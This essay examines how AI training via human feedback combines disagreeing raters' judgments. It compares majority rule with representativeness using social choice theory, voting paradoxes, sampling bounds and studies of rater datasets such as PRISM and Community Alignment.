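# Majority rule and representativeness when AI systems learn values from many people

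## How one system learns from people who disagree

Developers of AI language models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgments. People read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the marked ones more likely. These people often disagree. One wants a short answer where another wants detail, and one thinks a system should refuse a request that another finds harmless. Training has to combine their judgments into a single pattern of behaviour. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, deals with the same problem in elections.

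Two ideals that people call democratic apply when an AI system learns from people who disagree. Under majority rule, the system should follow whatever most people prefer. Under representativeness, its behaviour should reflect the whole population, including the people who would lose a vote. Both ideals lead to the same behaviour when nearly everyone agrees, but they can require different behaviour when the population is divided.

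### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on people recognising a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). A developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, gives it a prompt (a user's question or request) and collects two or more responses. A rater, a person whose judgments train or steer the system, then makes a pairwise comparison by saying which response is better.

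Behind the comparisons stands a fuller object, at least in theory. Each rater could rank all the responses, and A ≻ B ≻ C is the usual way to write that someone likes A best and C least. The profile is the full list of everyone's rankings:

$$(\succ_1, \succ_2, \ldots, \succ_n)$$

From a profile anyone can count how many raters prefer one response to another:

$$n(x,y) = \text{the number of raters } i \text{ for whom } x \succ_i y$$

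*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) is based on these head-to-head counts and uses 1,399 real profiles from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset. Most training data are much less complete. A small group of raters judges a sparse set of pairs, and nobody looks at most of the responses a model could give.

The first step of RLHF fills the gaps. The developer fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a score r meant to predict human preference. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

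$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out in his textbook on the method. Add ten to every score and the predictions stay the same. Two responses with equal scores should split the raters evenly, a gap of 0.2 should give the better one about 55% of the comparisons, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this sum over all of them:

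$$\sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))}\right)$$

The second step trains the policy, the system's rule for answering, which mathematicians describe as a probability π for each response. Training pushes the average score up, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

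KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. When raters disagree, a large β turns a small score gap into a large difference in how often the policy gives each response. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and raters split 55–45 between them, the score gap is 0.2. At the optimum for β = 10, the policy chooses the higher-scored response 88% of the time. For β = 50, it chooses the lower-scored one about once in 22,000 answers.

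Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process, alongside imitation of good examples and practice on tasks with checkable answers. AI-written feedback has replaced much of the human feedback, but he reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers in the documentation for its September 2026 models. Outsiders know little about the backgrounds of such workers. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models virtually stopped reporting this information about their raters after 2022.

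### Noise around an answer, and no single answer

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that raters disagree about it because they perceive it imperfectly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) state this assumption in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, writing that RLHF takes human preferences to reflect a ground-truth reward "up to noise".

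Sometimes people disagree because some of them made a mistake. Suppose 100 people compare two summaries of a report, one of which gets a date wrong, and 45 of them choose the faulty one because they were careless or in a hurry. As long as people do better than chance, asking more of them will settle which summary is better.

Suppose a user asks for a comic sketch about a religious leader, and 100 people compare a response that delivers the sketch as requested with one that tones it down. Fifty-five prefer the first and 45 the second. The split would stay near 55–45 if ten thousand people from the same population were asked, and any of the original 100 with settled views would give the same answer a week later. The 45 have not misread anything, but the reward model receives the same data as if they had. In either case, the data show only that one response won 55 of 100 comparisons, because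 nothing in the model's input identifies the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context".

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, using the individual judgments behind the published averages. Raters disagreed about which response was better, with at least one of them feeling strongly, in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The team read samples of these disputes by hand and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disputes in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and errors in the responses did in 14% and 24%. More than three quarters of the sampled disputes involved matters such as style, complexity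 or a vague prompt.

Disagreement over length is hardly a clash of moral values, so these figures do not show that raters disagree about ethics. They still matter, because a person who likes short answers is no more mistaken than one who likes long ones, and averaging their preferences does not reveal a correct length. Standard practice still treats the dissenters as mistaken. Developers commonly replace individual judgments with the majority's before training. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models in the usual ways, the score gaps between paired responses were similar whether raters had agreed or disagreed about the pair. Training on every individual judgment did not fix this.

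A serious objection is that some of this disagreement reflects no opinion at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on. They split the usual thinking into three assumptions: people have preferences about the responses, the task captures those preferences, and combining the answers recovers the true signal. They challenge the first two, whereas critics of RLHF mostly attack the third.

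Researchers looked for raters who had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points, while the rest were reasonably consistent. One rater scored an identical stock greeting 10, 50 and 100. In 44 cases, someone gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange, and the team judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference. That sample is small and contains only inconsistent answers, so it is weak evidence of how common answers without a real preference are in general. Still, the finding shows that recorded disagreement can overstate how far people's values differ. Raters may also interpret the instructions differently. If "helpful" means informative to one person and comforting to another, the better remedy is to ask a clearer question.

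Removing inconsistent raters before aggregating the rest can change whose standards prevail, even if the person doing it thinks of it as cleaning the data. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the inconsistent raters were also more lenient, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. And however good the screening is, people with stable and sincere views will still disagree on some questions.

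For those questions, fitting one score amounts to holding a vote. The score puts the responses in a single order, the policy follows that order, and only some raters get what they wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they badly need, and nobody at the company decided that this trade was fair.

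The training objective, the formula that sets how heavily training penalises each kind of misfit between scores and judgments, takes the place of that decision. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats this formula as the voting rule, because changing it can produce a different winner from the same judgments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to every method of learning from preferences and concludes that none of them is neutral between values. That seems correct, since a system has a voting rule even if its developer never examines it.

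### One profile, three outcomes

The request for a comic sketch, now with three possible responses, can illustrate the choice of rule. A is the sketch as ordered, B is a gentler version, and C is a refusal. The 100 raters all have settled views, and we assume for now that they are exactly the people whose views should count.

- 55 raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C. They want the sketch as ordered and like a refusal least.
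- 45 raters rank B ≻ C ≻ A. They want the gentler version, and would sooner see a refusal than the full sketch.

Three head-to-head contests follow from this profile.

| Contest | Raters for the first | Raters for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 | 45 |
| A against C | 55 | 45 |
| B against C | 100 | 0 |

A wins both of its contests, so it is the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in a one-on-one comparison. Anyone who believes in majority rule has a strong reason to choose A, since 55 of the 100 raters prefer it to either rival. But the other 45 raters like A least.

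The Borda count uses each rater's whole ranking. A response earns one point for every response a rater ranks below it, and its score is the sum of its points from all raters. With three responses, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

- A gets 55 × 2 + 45 × 0 = 110.
- B gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145.
- C gets 55 × 0 + 45 × 1 = 45.

B wins comfortably. The argument for B is that every rater ranks it first or second, but it loses a head-to-head vote against A.

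The third approach uses both answers instead of picking one winner. A policy is a set of probabilities, so the system can give A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, matching the shares of first choices. Each group then gets its favourite answer in proportion to its size, which is the idea behind proportional rules. The drawback is that the same request can get different answers on different days, and 45% of the time the system gives B even though a majority prefers A.

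A reward model cannot stay neutral among these raters by describing them accurately, because no three Bradley–Terry scores reproduce their choices. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B, so the formula puts A's score 0.2 above B's. A also wins 55% against C, which puts A 0.2 above C. B and C must then have equal scores, which predicts an even split between them, but all 100 raters prefer B to C. More data will not remove the mismatch. The fitted scores must get some of the counts wrong, and the way the fitting procedure spreads the error determines which response ranks first. Under idealised conditions, the standard procedure ranks the responses in Borda order, which puts B first.

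The conflict also does not depend on a particular choice of numbers. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 ballots over three options in which three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls the choice of method "itself a value judgment".

In the example, the same judgments from the same 100 people produce A under one reasonable rule, B under another and a mixture under a third. A developer who trains a system on those judgments will end up with one of these results or something near it. Which one should the system learn?

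## What "representative" can mean

The comic-sketch example assumed that its 100 raters were the right people to ask. Real raters stand in for a much larger public, and people call a system trained on their ratings "representative" in three senses. In a matched sample, the people consulted resemble the population. A true majority verdict is the decision that a majority of the whole population would make. Proportionate outcomes reflect groups in proportion to their size, so a group that makes up 45% of the population gets what it wants about 45% of the time.

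A developer can have one without the others. Suppose the public divides 55–45 in favor of the full sketch, as the raters did. A company that asks five of its own engineers, who all want the full sketch, has an unrepresentative sample but still reaches the majority verdict. If it recruits 100 people who mirror the public and trains the system on the majority's choice, the sample is representative and the verdict is correct, but 45% of the public get the response they like least every time they ask. If it keeps the same 100 people but has the system mix the full sketch and the gentler version in proportion to public support, the outcomes are proportionate but no longer follow the majority verdict.

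A "representative sample" sounds like a safeguard for minorities, but all it guarantees them is an accurate count.

### Being heard and being resembled

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), complained that people used the word democracy for both government "by the whole people, equally represented" and government "by a mere majority of the people, exclusively represented". He thought that existing democracies offered only the second. Each British constituency returned whoever got the most votes, so everyone who had voted for a loser had no member of parliament. Mill wanted seats in proportion to votes. He backed a scheme by Thomas Hare, which divided the number of voters by the number of seats and gave a seat to any candidate who collected that many votes from anywhere in the country.

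Mill objected to shutting the minority out of the assembly, but he did not demand proportionate outcomes. He accepted that when an assembly votes, "the minority must of course be overruled". By that standard, majority rule among a matched sample of raters is nearly what he asked for, but it lacks the debate that members of parliament have before they vote. Raters usually judge responses alone, so those in the majority don't hear the minority's reasons.

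Mill also argued that a majority in parliament can easily represent only a minority of voters, which matters even to people who care only about majority rule. If every member wins a seat with 51% of the vote, and 51% of members vote for a law, those members were elected by about 26% of voters. The other voters either backed a losing candidate or elected someone who voted against the law.

The same thing can happen when developers reduce each group of raters to its majority before training. Suppose nine raters are split into three groups of three, and each group compares a blunt response and a gentle one to a different but similar prompt. Four raters prefer the blunt response, two in one group and two in another. Blunt wins on two of the three prompts, but if the developer had kept all nine judgments, gentle would have won five to four.

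Mill thought the only possible answer to his argument was that local defeats even out, because an opinion that loses in one place wins in another. He agreed that this was roughly true in the Britain of his day, but he expected it to stop being true once every adult could vote, because manual labourers would then be the majority in every constituency and no other class could win anywhere. An AI system that answers millions of requests raises the same issue, because most people can tolerate losing some of the time, but some groups may lose every time.

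Resembling people is also different from acting for them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats as the common starting point for the subject, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation. The formalistic view concerns how representatives get their position and how people can remove them. The symbolic view concerns whether the people they represent accept them. The descriptive view concerns whether representatives resemble those people, and the substantive view concerns whether they serve those people's interests.

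Raters who match the census resemble the population, but they meet few other standards of representation. Nobody elected them, nobody outside the company can dismiss them, and most users do not know they exist. Pitkin objected that descriptive representation left "no room for representation as accountability". For her, representing meant "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". That standard applies to the trained system and its developer. A college-admissions assistant would fail it by not mentioning grants that poorer students need, even if the company had carefully matched its raters to the population.

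*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that German has separate words for the two ideas, *vertreten* for acting for someone and *darstellen* for portraying. It also notes that portraying something always means portraying it *as* something. So a sample matched on age, gender and ethnicity portrays the public as a mix of ages, genders and ethnicities, and it can still badly misrepresent the public's religion or politics.

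Other theorists have defended resemblance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Phillips argued that members of excluded groups raise interests that everyone else had overlooked, and Jane Mansbridge argued that resemblance matters most where trust is low or where a group has not yet fully worked out what it wants. Both points seem right, but they apply more strongly to people who write prompts and candidate responses than to raters who only choose between two texts. Iris Marion Young warned that a Latino representative may end up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay ones. A handful of raters from a small group can likewise speak for some of its members at the expense of others.

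### When a majority loses most of the votes

The true majority verdict on a single yes/no question is easy to define. But an AI system has to settle many questions at once, and most people can dislike the resulting set of answers even though a majority chose each one. In this example, five raters vote on three questions about how an assistant should behave.

| Rater | Add warnings to medical answers? | Swear when asked to? | Give opinions on politics? | Agrees with the result on |
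|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Yes wins every question. Raters 4 and 5 get their way on all three, while raters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two. In a vote between the whole package and its exact opposite, the opposite would win by three votes to two. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) introduce the problem with this same pattern of votes in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. The problem is named after the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who first described it, according to *The Price of Majority Support* (2022).

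The paradox needs close votes. If the majorities average at least three quarters across the questions, it cannot happen, and the reason is short. Suppose that more than half the voters each agreed with the result on less than half the questions. Even if everyone else agreed with all of it, average agreement would be below

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

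In the table it is 60%. For the paradox to arise, some voters must also disagree on many questions. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a proof that it cannot arise if no two voters differ on more than about 41% of the questions. Raters 1 and 2 differ on two thirds of them. So the paradox is possible only on contested matters, where the choice between majority rule and representativeness matters anyway.

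Changing one answer in the package can please many more people. Suppose the assistant adds warnings and swears but keeps its political opinions to itself. Raters 1, 2, 4 and 5 now each agree with two of the three answers, so four people out of five get most of what they want, compared with two before. However, rater 3 gets nothing, and the system goes against the majority on the political question. Baharav and colleagues report that when all questions count equally, there is always a package that agrees with the majority on more than half of them and does not lose a vote against the opposite package. When voters disagree about which questions are important, this is no longer guaranteed, and the packages that do not lose such a vote can be very far from the majority's answers.

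One can defend determining what the majority wants question by question, because users see one answer at a time, and each answer then pleases more people than it disappoints. This argument is good for occasional users but weaker for someone who relies on the system every day for years, since that person is affected by the whole set of answers. In standard training, raters compare single responses and never see the overall policy that their judgments produce.

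### Learning a majority's view from a sample

Developers also have to guess what the public wants from what some raters have said. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models this problem for juries and parliaments as well as for language models. The simplest version of the model has four parts:

- a set of yes/no issues, each with a weight for its importance;
- a population, in which some share of people holds each view on each issue;
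- a sample S of person–issue pairs, which someone collects by repeatedly drawing an issue according to its weight, drawing a person at random and recording that person's view of that issue alone;
- a limited set of candidate policies, each of them a complete list of answers to all the issues.

The set of candidate policies is limited because a language model cannot learn every pattern of behaviour. Behaviour learned on one kind of request carries over to others. If every policy the model can learn is either blunt about both essays and grief or gentle about both, raters cannot get blunt feedback on essays and gentle responses to grief, even if they all want that combination.

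Qiu measures how good a policy C is by its expected agreement with the population:

$$U(C) = \text{the chance that a random person agrees with } C \text{ on a random issue}$$

For the all-Yes package in the table, U is 9 agreements out of 15, or 60%. Nobody can observe U directly, so the developer picks the candidate policy with the highest agreement within the sample, $U_S(C)$. Qiu calls this majority vote, because each recorded view counts as one vote for the policies that agree with it.

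The danger is overfitting. Among a great many candidate policies, one may agree with the sample by luck and with the public hardly at all. Qiu's generalization bound tells how much data prevents this. It uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility: the largest number of issues on which the candidate policies can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Write d for that number. If the sample contains at least

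$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, d \left(\log d + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

recorded views, where c is a constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate policy's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population.

It follows that majority vote comes close to the best policy available. Let Ĉ be the policy that wins on the sample and C* the one that the population agrees with most. Then

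$$U(\hat{C}) \;\ge\; U_S(\hat{C}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; U_S(C^*) - \epsilon \;\ge\; U(C^*) - 2\epsilon$$

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle one holds because Ĉ scored highest on the sample. Ĉ therefore falls short of the best possible agreement by at most 2ε.

Under this formula, halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many judgments, and a more flexible model also needs more. A developer can't use it to calculate how many judgments to collect, because c is unspecified and d is enormous for a large neural network. The formula also assumes that each judgment comes from a different person. Real datasets often contain hundreds of judgments from the same rater, and a thousand more from that rater would add very little information about everyone else.

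The larger problem is that U doesn't reflect how wins are distributed among people. Suppose 100 people split 55–45 on each of 100 requests. The same 55 people might win every time, so that the other 45 never get an answer they like. Or the losers might rotate, so that each person wins 55 times and loses 45 times. U is 55% in both cases, and majority vote is equally successful by Qiu's measure, though hardly anyone would call the two equally fair.

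More data of this kind would not reveal the difference, because each entry is one person's view of one issue. To find out whether the same people keep losing, a developer has to ask the same people many questions and keep track of who gave which answer. Qiu does prove that no group smaller than half the population can dictate the result, but this protects the public from a minority and gives the minority nothing. (For issues with three or more possible answers, Qiu also proves impossibility theorems.)

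### How many people it takes

For one yes/no question the sample size is easy to work out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often a random sample misleads. If a share ½ + γ of the population says yes, and n people answer independently, then

$$P(\text{yes fails to win in the sample}) \le e^{-2n\gamma^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln 20 / 2γ², or about 1.5/γ².

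| True majority | People needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 600 |
| 51% | about 15,000 |

The inequality overestimates how many people are needed. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 270 people for a 55% majority and 6,800 for a 51% majority. With either method, a margin five times narrower requires 25 times as many people.

Developers almost never ask that many people about the same prompt. Many preference datasets have one rater per prompt, and ten counts as a lot. With eleven raters, a 55% majority would lose the vote about 37% of the time. A reward model partly compensates by pooling similar prompts, which works as long as people split the same way on all of them. On close questions, what a system learns as the majority's view may just be noise. Mistaking the minority's answer for the majority's does little harm by Qiu's measure, since a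 51% answer pleases barely more people than a 49% one, but it does weaken the claim that the learned answer has the majority's authority.

Random samples are less reliable for small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population supplies about 20 people in a random sample of 1,000, but the number could easily be as low as 11 or as high as 29. By Hoeffding's inequality, 20 people can reliably reveal the group's majority view only if at least about 77% of the group agree. To get 600 members by random sampling, a developer would have to recruit about 30,000 people. Deliberately recruiting extra members is much cheaper and shows what the group thinks. But once the developer weights the sample to match the population, the group still has only 2% of the votes under majority rule, and 20 votes in 1,000 change the result only when the other 980 are almost evenly split.

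These calculations assume random draws from the right population. If the pool of raters is skewed, a bigger sample only makes the developer more confident of the wrong answer. Suppose older and younger people each make up half of the public, and 70% of the older and 40% of the younger prefer response A. A then has a 55% majority. In a pool that is 80% young, only 46% prefer it. Asking a million people from that pool would not fix the error, but a developer who knew the raters' ages could correct for it by giving the older ones more weight.

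### Who the raters are

Developers of major models no longer report who their raters are, so the best evidence comes from open datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the online platform Prolific in late 2023. Each person filled in a survey, then talked with several of 21 language models and rated their responses. For Britain and the United States, the team recruited samples of at least 300 people to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though some skew remained. The dataset as a whole leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Researchers still use this older dataset, most recently in *PRISM-X* (2026), because so few others link ratings to the people who gave them.

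*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset that Meta released. A data-labelling firm supplied 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The paper compares Community Alignment with PRISM and HH, Anthropic's older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

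| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
| Records which rater gave which judgment | no | yes | yes |

HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM but fewer than a tenth as many people, who made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average. As evidence about the public, its sample size is the number of people, 115, not the number of comparisons. The Meta team doesn't call even the balanced subset of Community Alignment "representative". It keeps that word for a separate survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling firm YouGov also matched on education and region.

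That survey found that the responses raters choose between can be too alike, a problem that no choice of raters can fix. Participants in the five countries chose between four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the team had written or selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the English answers of the 21 language models tested clustered around secular values and self-expression, and fitted only 41% of the participants' preference scores. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the ordinary way, about 85% of the sets contained nothing that expressed traditional values. A grieving religious rater who would like an answer that mentions faith cannot choose one if all four are secular.

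Zhang and colleagues at Meta then tried to train models towards each kind of value, with an AI judge picking the preferred responses. When they used PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones only about as often as expected by chance. When they had a single model write four responses reflecting diverse values, win rates rose to between 70% and 90%. The experiment tests whether a method can learn a preference at all, not how many people hold it. It also shows that a developer can recruit a perfect cross-section of the public and still learn little about how their values differ if the responses people compare don't reflect those differences.

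Kirk and colleagues tested whether the make-up of a sample changes which model it picks for everybody. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the census-matched samples, as well as groups of 100 who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the team checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups more often picked a worse model. In the American sample, groups of men picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by mixed groups of the same size.

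The all-white groups' choices suited the American population better, on average, than those of representative groups, but left people who were not white worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups, because the average does not reflect the minority's loss separately. The same is true of U in Qiu's model. The test involved choosing between finished models from 2023, so it does not show how large the effect would be when a developer trains a new one.

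In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models using a lottery with quotas, the method that organisers use to fill citizens' assemblies. From the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable data, they drew a panel of 145, the largest that could meet the quotas. It roughly matched American adults on seven traits, including religion, education and employment. They trained one version of Meta's Llama model on the panel's judgments alone and another on all the raters' judgments, weighting each rater by the chance that the lottery would pick them. An AI judge then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on.

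The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons. The reweighted model beat the full-pool model in only 52.0%. This gap is odd because the team also proved that reweighting trains a model toward the average of the goals that all possible panels would set. If the panel model's lead came entirely from a better match to the American public, the two methods should have gained about the same. Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel, so part of its lead may come from which 145 people the lottery picked. They ruled out one other explanation, that the panel's model had changed more during training. The 52% is probably the better estimate of the effect of demographic matching here, which was small. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the American part of the study, which may have weakened the effect.

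On some questions, matching raters' backgrounds to the population's may hardly matter. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters judge what someone should do in everyday situations, with ten raters per situation. Raters in every recorded demographic group were about equally likely to favour actions that showed a given trait. Where groups are this similar, the number of raters matters much more than their backgrounds. But the researchers recommend repeating the study with a wider range of cultures.

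People in an ideal sample would still disagree. In PRISM's American sample, when the most popular of the 21 models was among the four or fewer offered to a participant, it was that participant's top choice only 45% of the time. However well a group mirrored the country, if it had picked one model for everyone, most people would have been given a model that was not their first choice.

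## When the majority's choice should prevail

The obvious argument for majority rule is that it leaves the fewest people on the losing side when a divided public has to live with one answer. Four more careful arguments are based on fairness, each person's odds of winning, the chance of finding the right answer, and equal respect. All of them work best for a choice between two options, because with three or more, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The arguments rest on different premises, so a case that defeats one may not defeat the others.

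### Four conditions that only one rule meets

Suppose people vote between two responses, x and y, and may abstain. A voting rule turns every possible list of votes into a result: x, y or a tie. Even with three voters who never abstain there are 6,561 such rules, because there are eight possible lists of votes and each can lead to any of three results. Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them these names:

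- Universal domain: the rule produces a result for every possible list of votes.
- Anonymity: if people trade votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is x or a tie, and someone then moves towards x while nobody else moves, the result is x.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can affect the result. Suppose that among 100 people, 45 vote for x, 45 vote for y and 10 abstain, and the rule picks x. If everyone who voted switched sides, neutrality would require y to win. But the counts would still be 45 and 45, so the result could not change. Picking y leads to the same contradiction, so the rule must declare a tie. If one of the ten abstainers then votes for x, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favor of x. It also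 keeps x winning as the other nine vote for x, so x wins 55 to 45. The same steps work for any numbers and for a majority on the other side.

Anyone who rejects majority rule must reject at least one of the four conditions, and the philosopher Ben Saunders (2005) doubts that all of them are always desirable. He finds the requirement that a vote produce a result relatively uncontroversial, since people vote to avoid fighting and leaving a question undecided risks a fight. A trained system also has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing. Anonymity means that voters count equally, and the main objection to it is that some people have far more at stake than others.

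Neutrality is harder to defend as a general rule. Courts break it by presuming that a defendant is innocent. A developer might likewise let an assistant state drug doses only if two thirds of raters approve. Of 100 raters, 34 could then overrule 66. The bias can also be larger than it looks. In a model of large elections where voting is optional and takes some effort, *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* finds that a two-thirds rule gives one side's preferences four times the weight of the other's. A bias that large needs a good reason, such as the harm a wrong dose can do. No similar reason supports a bias towards long or short answers.

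A rule that requires 60% support for either response to win fails positive responsiveness, because one extra vote no longer breaks a tie. Someone who distrusts narrow results might still want it, and the worry is sensible because small samples often get a 55–45 split wrong. But the system has to do something when support is at 55%, and whatever it does becomes the favored option, which brings back the problem with neutrality.

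May's definition of a rule includes two further assumptions that he doesn't list as conditions. Votes record which option people prefer but not how strongly, and the result is always x, y or a tie, never "x with probability 55%". The theorem fails if either assumption is dropped. If people score both responses out of ten, choosing the one with the higher average also treats all people equally and both options equally, and it responds to every change of mind. Drawing one voter at random and following that vote gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, and each extra vote for an option makes it more likely to win.

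### Better odds for each person

The political scientist Douglas Rae considered a voter who does not yet know what the votes will be about. Suppose this voter gains 1 when the result matches their vote and 0 when it doesn't, and everyone is equally likely to favor either option, independently of the others. Taylor (1969), in *Critique and comment*, proved Rae's result that simple majority rule is then the best choice. Majority rule always satisfies the larger side, so no other rule can satisfy more people. It therefore gives the highest average chance of winning, and it gives everyone the same chance.

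| Rule for three people | A person's chance of getting their way |
|---|---|
| Majority | 75% |
| x wins only if all three want it | 62.5% |
| One fixed person decides | 100% for that person, 50% for each of the others |
| Coin toss | 50% |

The fixed decider does better than anyone does under majority rule, but the average for the three is only 67%.

Majority rule's advantage over a coin toss almost disappears in larger groups. It is 4 percentage points for 101 people and 0.04 points for a million, because a million people who are each equally likely to favor either option will split almost evenly. The argument works better for a large public when the split is known. If 55% want one response and 45% want the other, a person who didn't know which side they were on would choose majority rule, because it gives them a 55% chance of getting their way instead of 45%.

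Real people, however, know which side they are on. Someone who has wanted gentler answers for years, in a population that mostly wants blunt ones, can predict that they will keep losing. A good average doesn't help people who lose every time. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0 also assumes that winning matters equally to everyone.

### When the majority is probably right

Some disagreements have a right answer. For these the French mathematician Condorcet offered an argument in 1785 that makes no appeal to fairness. Suppose 101 people vote on which of two summaries gets the facts right, each of them is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

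$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each person has a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, the chance that the majority is correct approaches certainty as more people join. This result depends on each person being right more often than not, on people judging independently, and on the question having a right answer.

If each person is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority a 2% chance of being right. Raters can be wrong more often than right. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that when a subject is beyond raters' expertise, they judge answers by fluency, confidence and length. If a developer pairs a polished false answer with a clumsy true one, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely.

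Independence is the easier premise to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that raters who never talk to each other still don't judge independently, because shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot room push many of them towards the same mistake. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four fifths of prompts, and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a false answer looks convincing. A single rater is right 62% of the time. The majority of a million raters is almost certain to be right on the easy prompts and wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more raters won't improve on that.

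AI-written feedback has replaced much of the human kind, so it matters how reliable a majority vote among AI judges is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such case.

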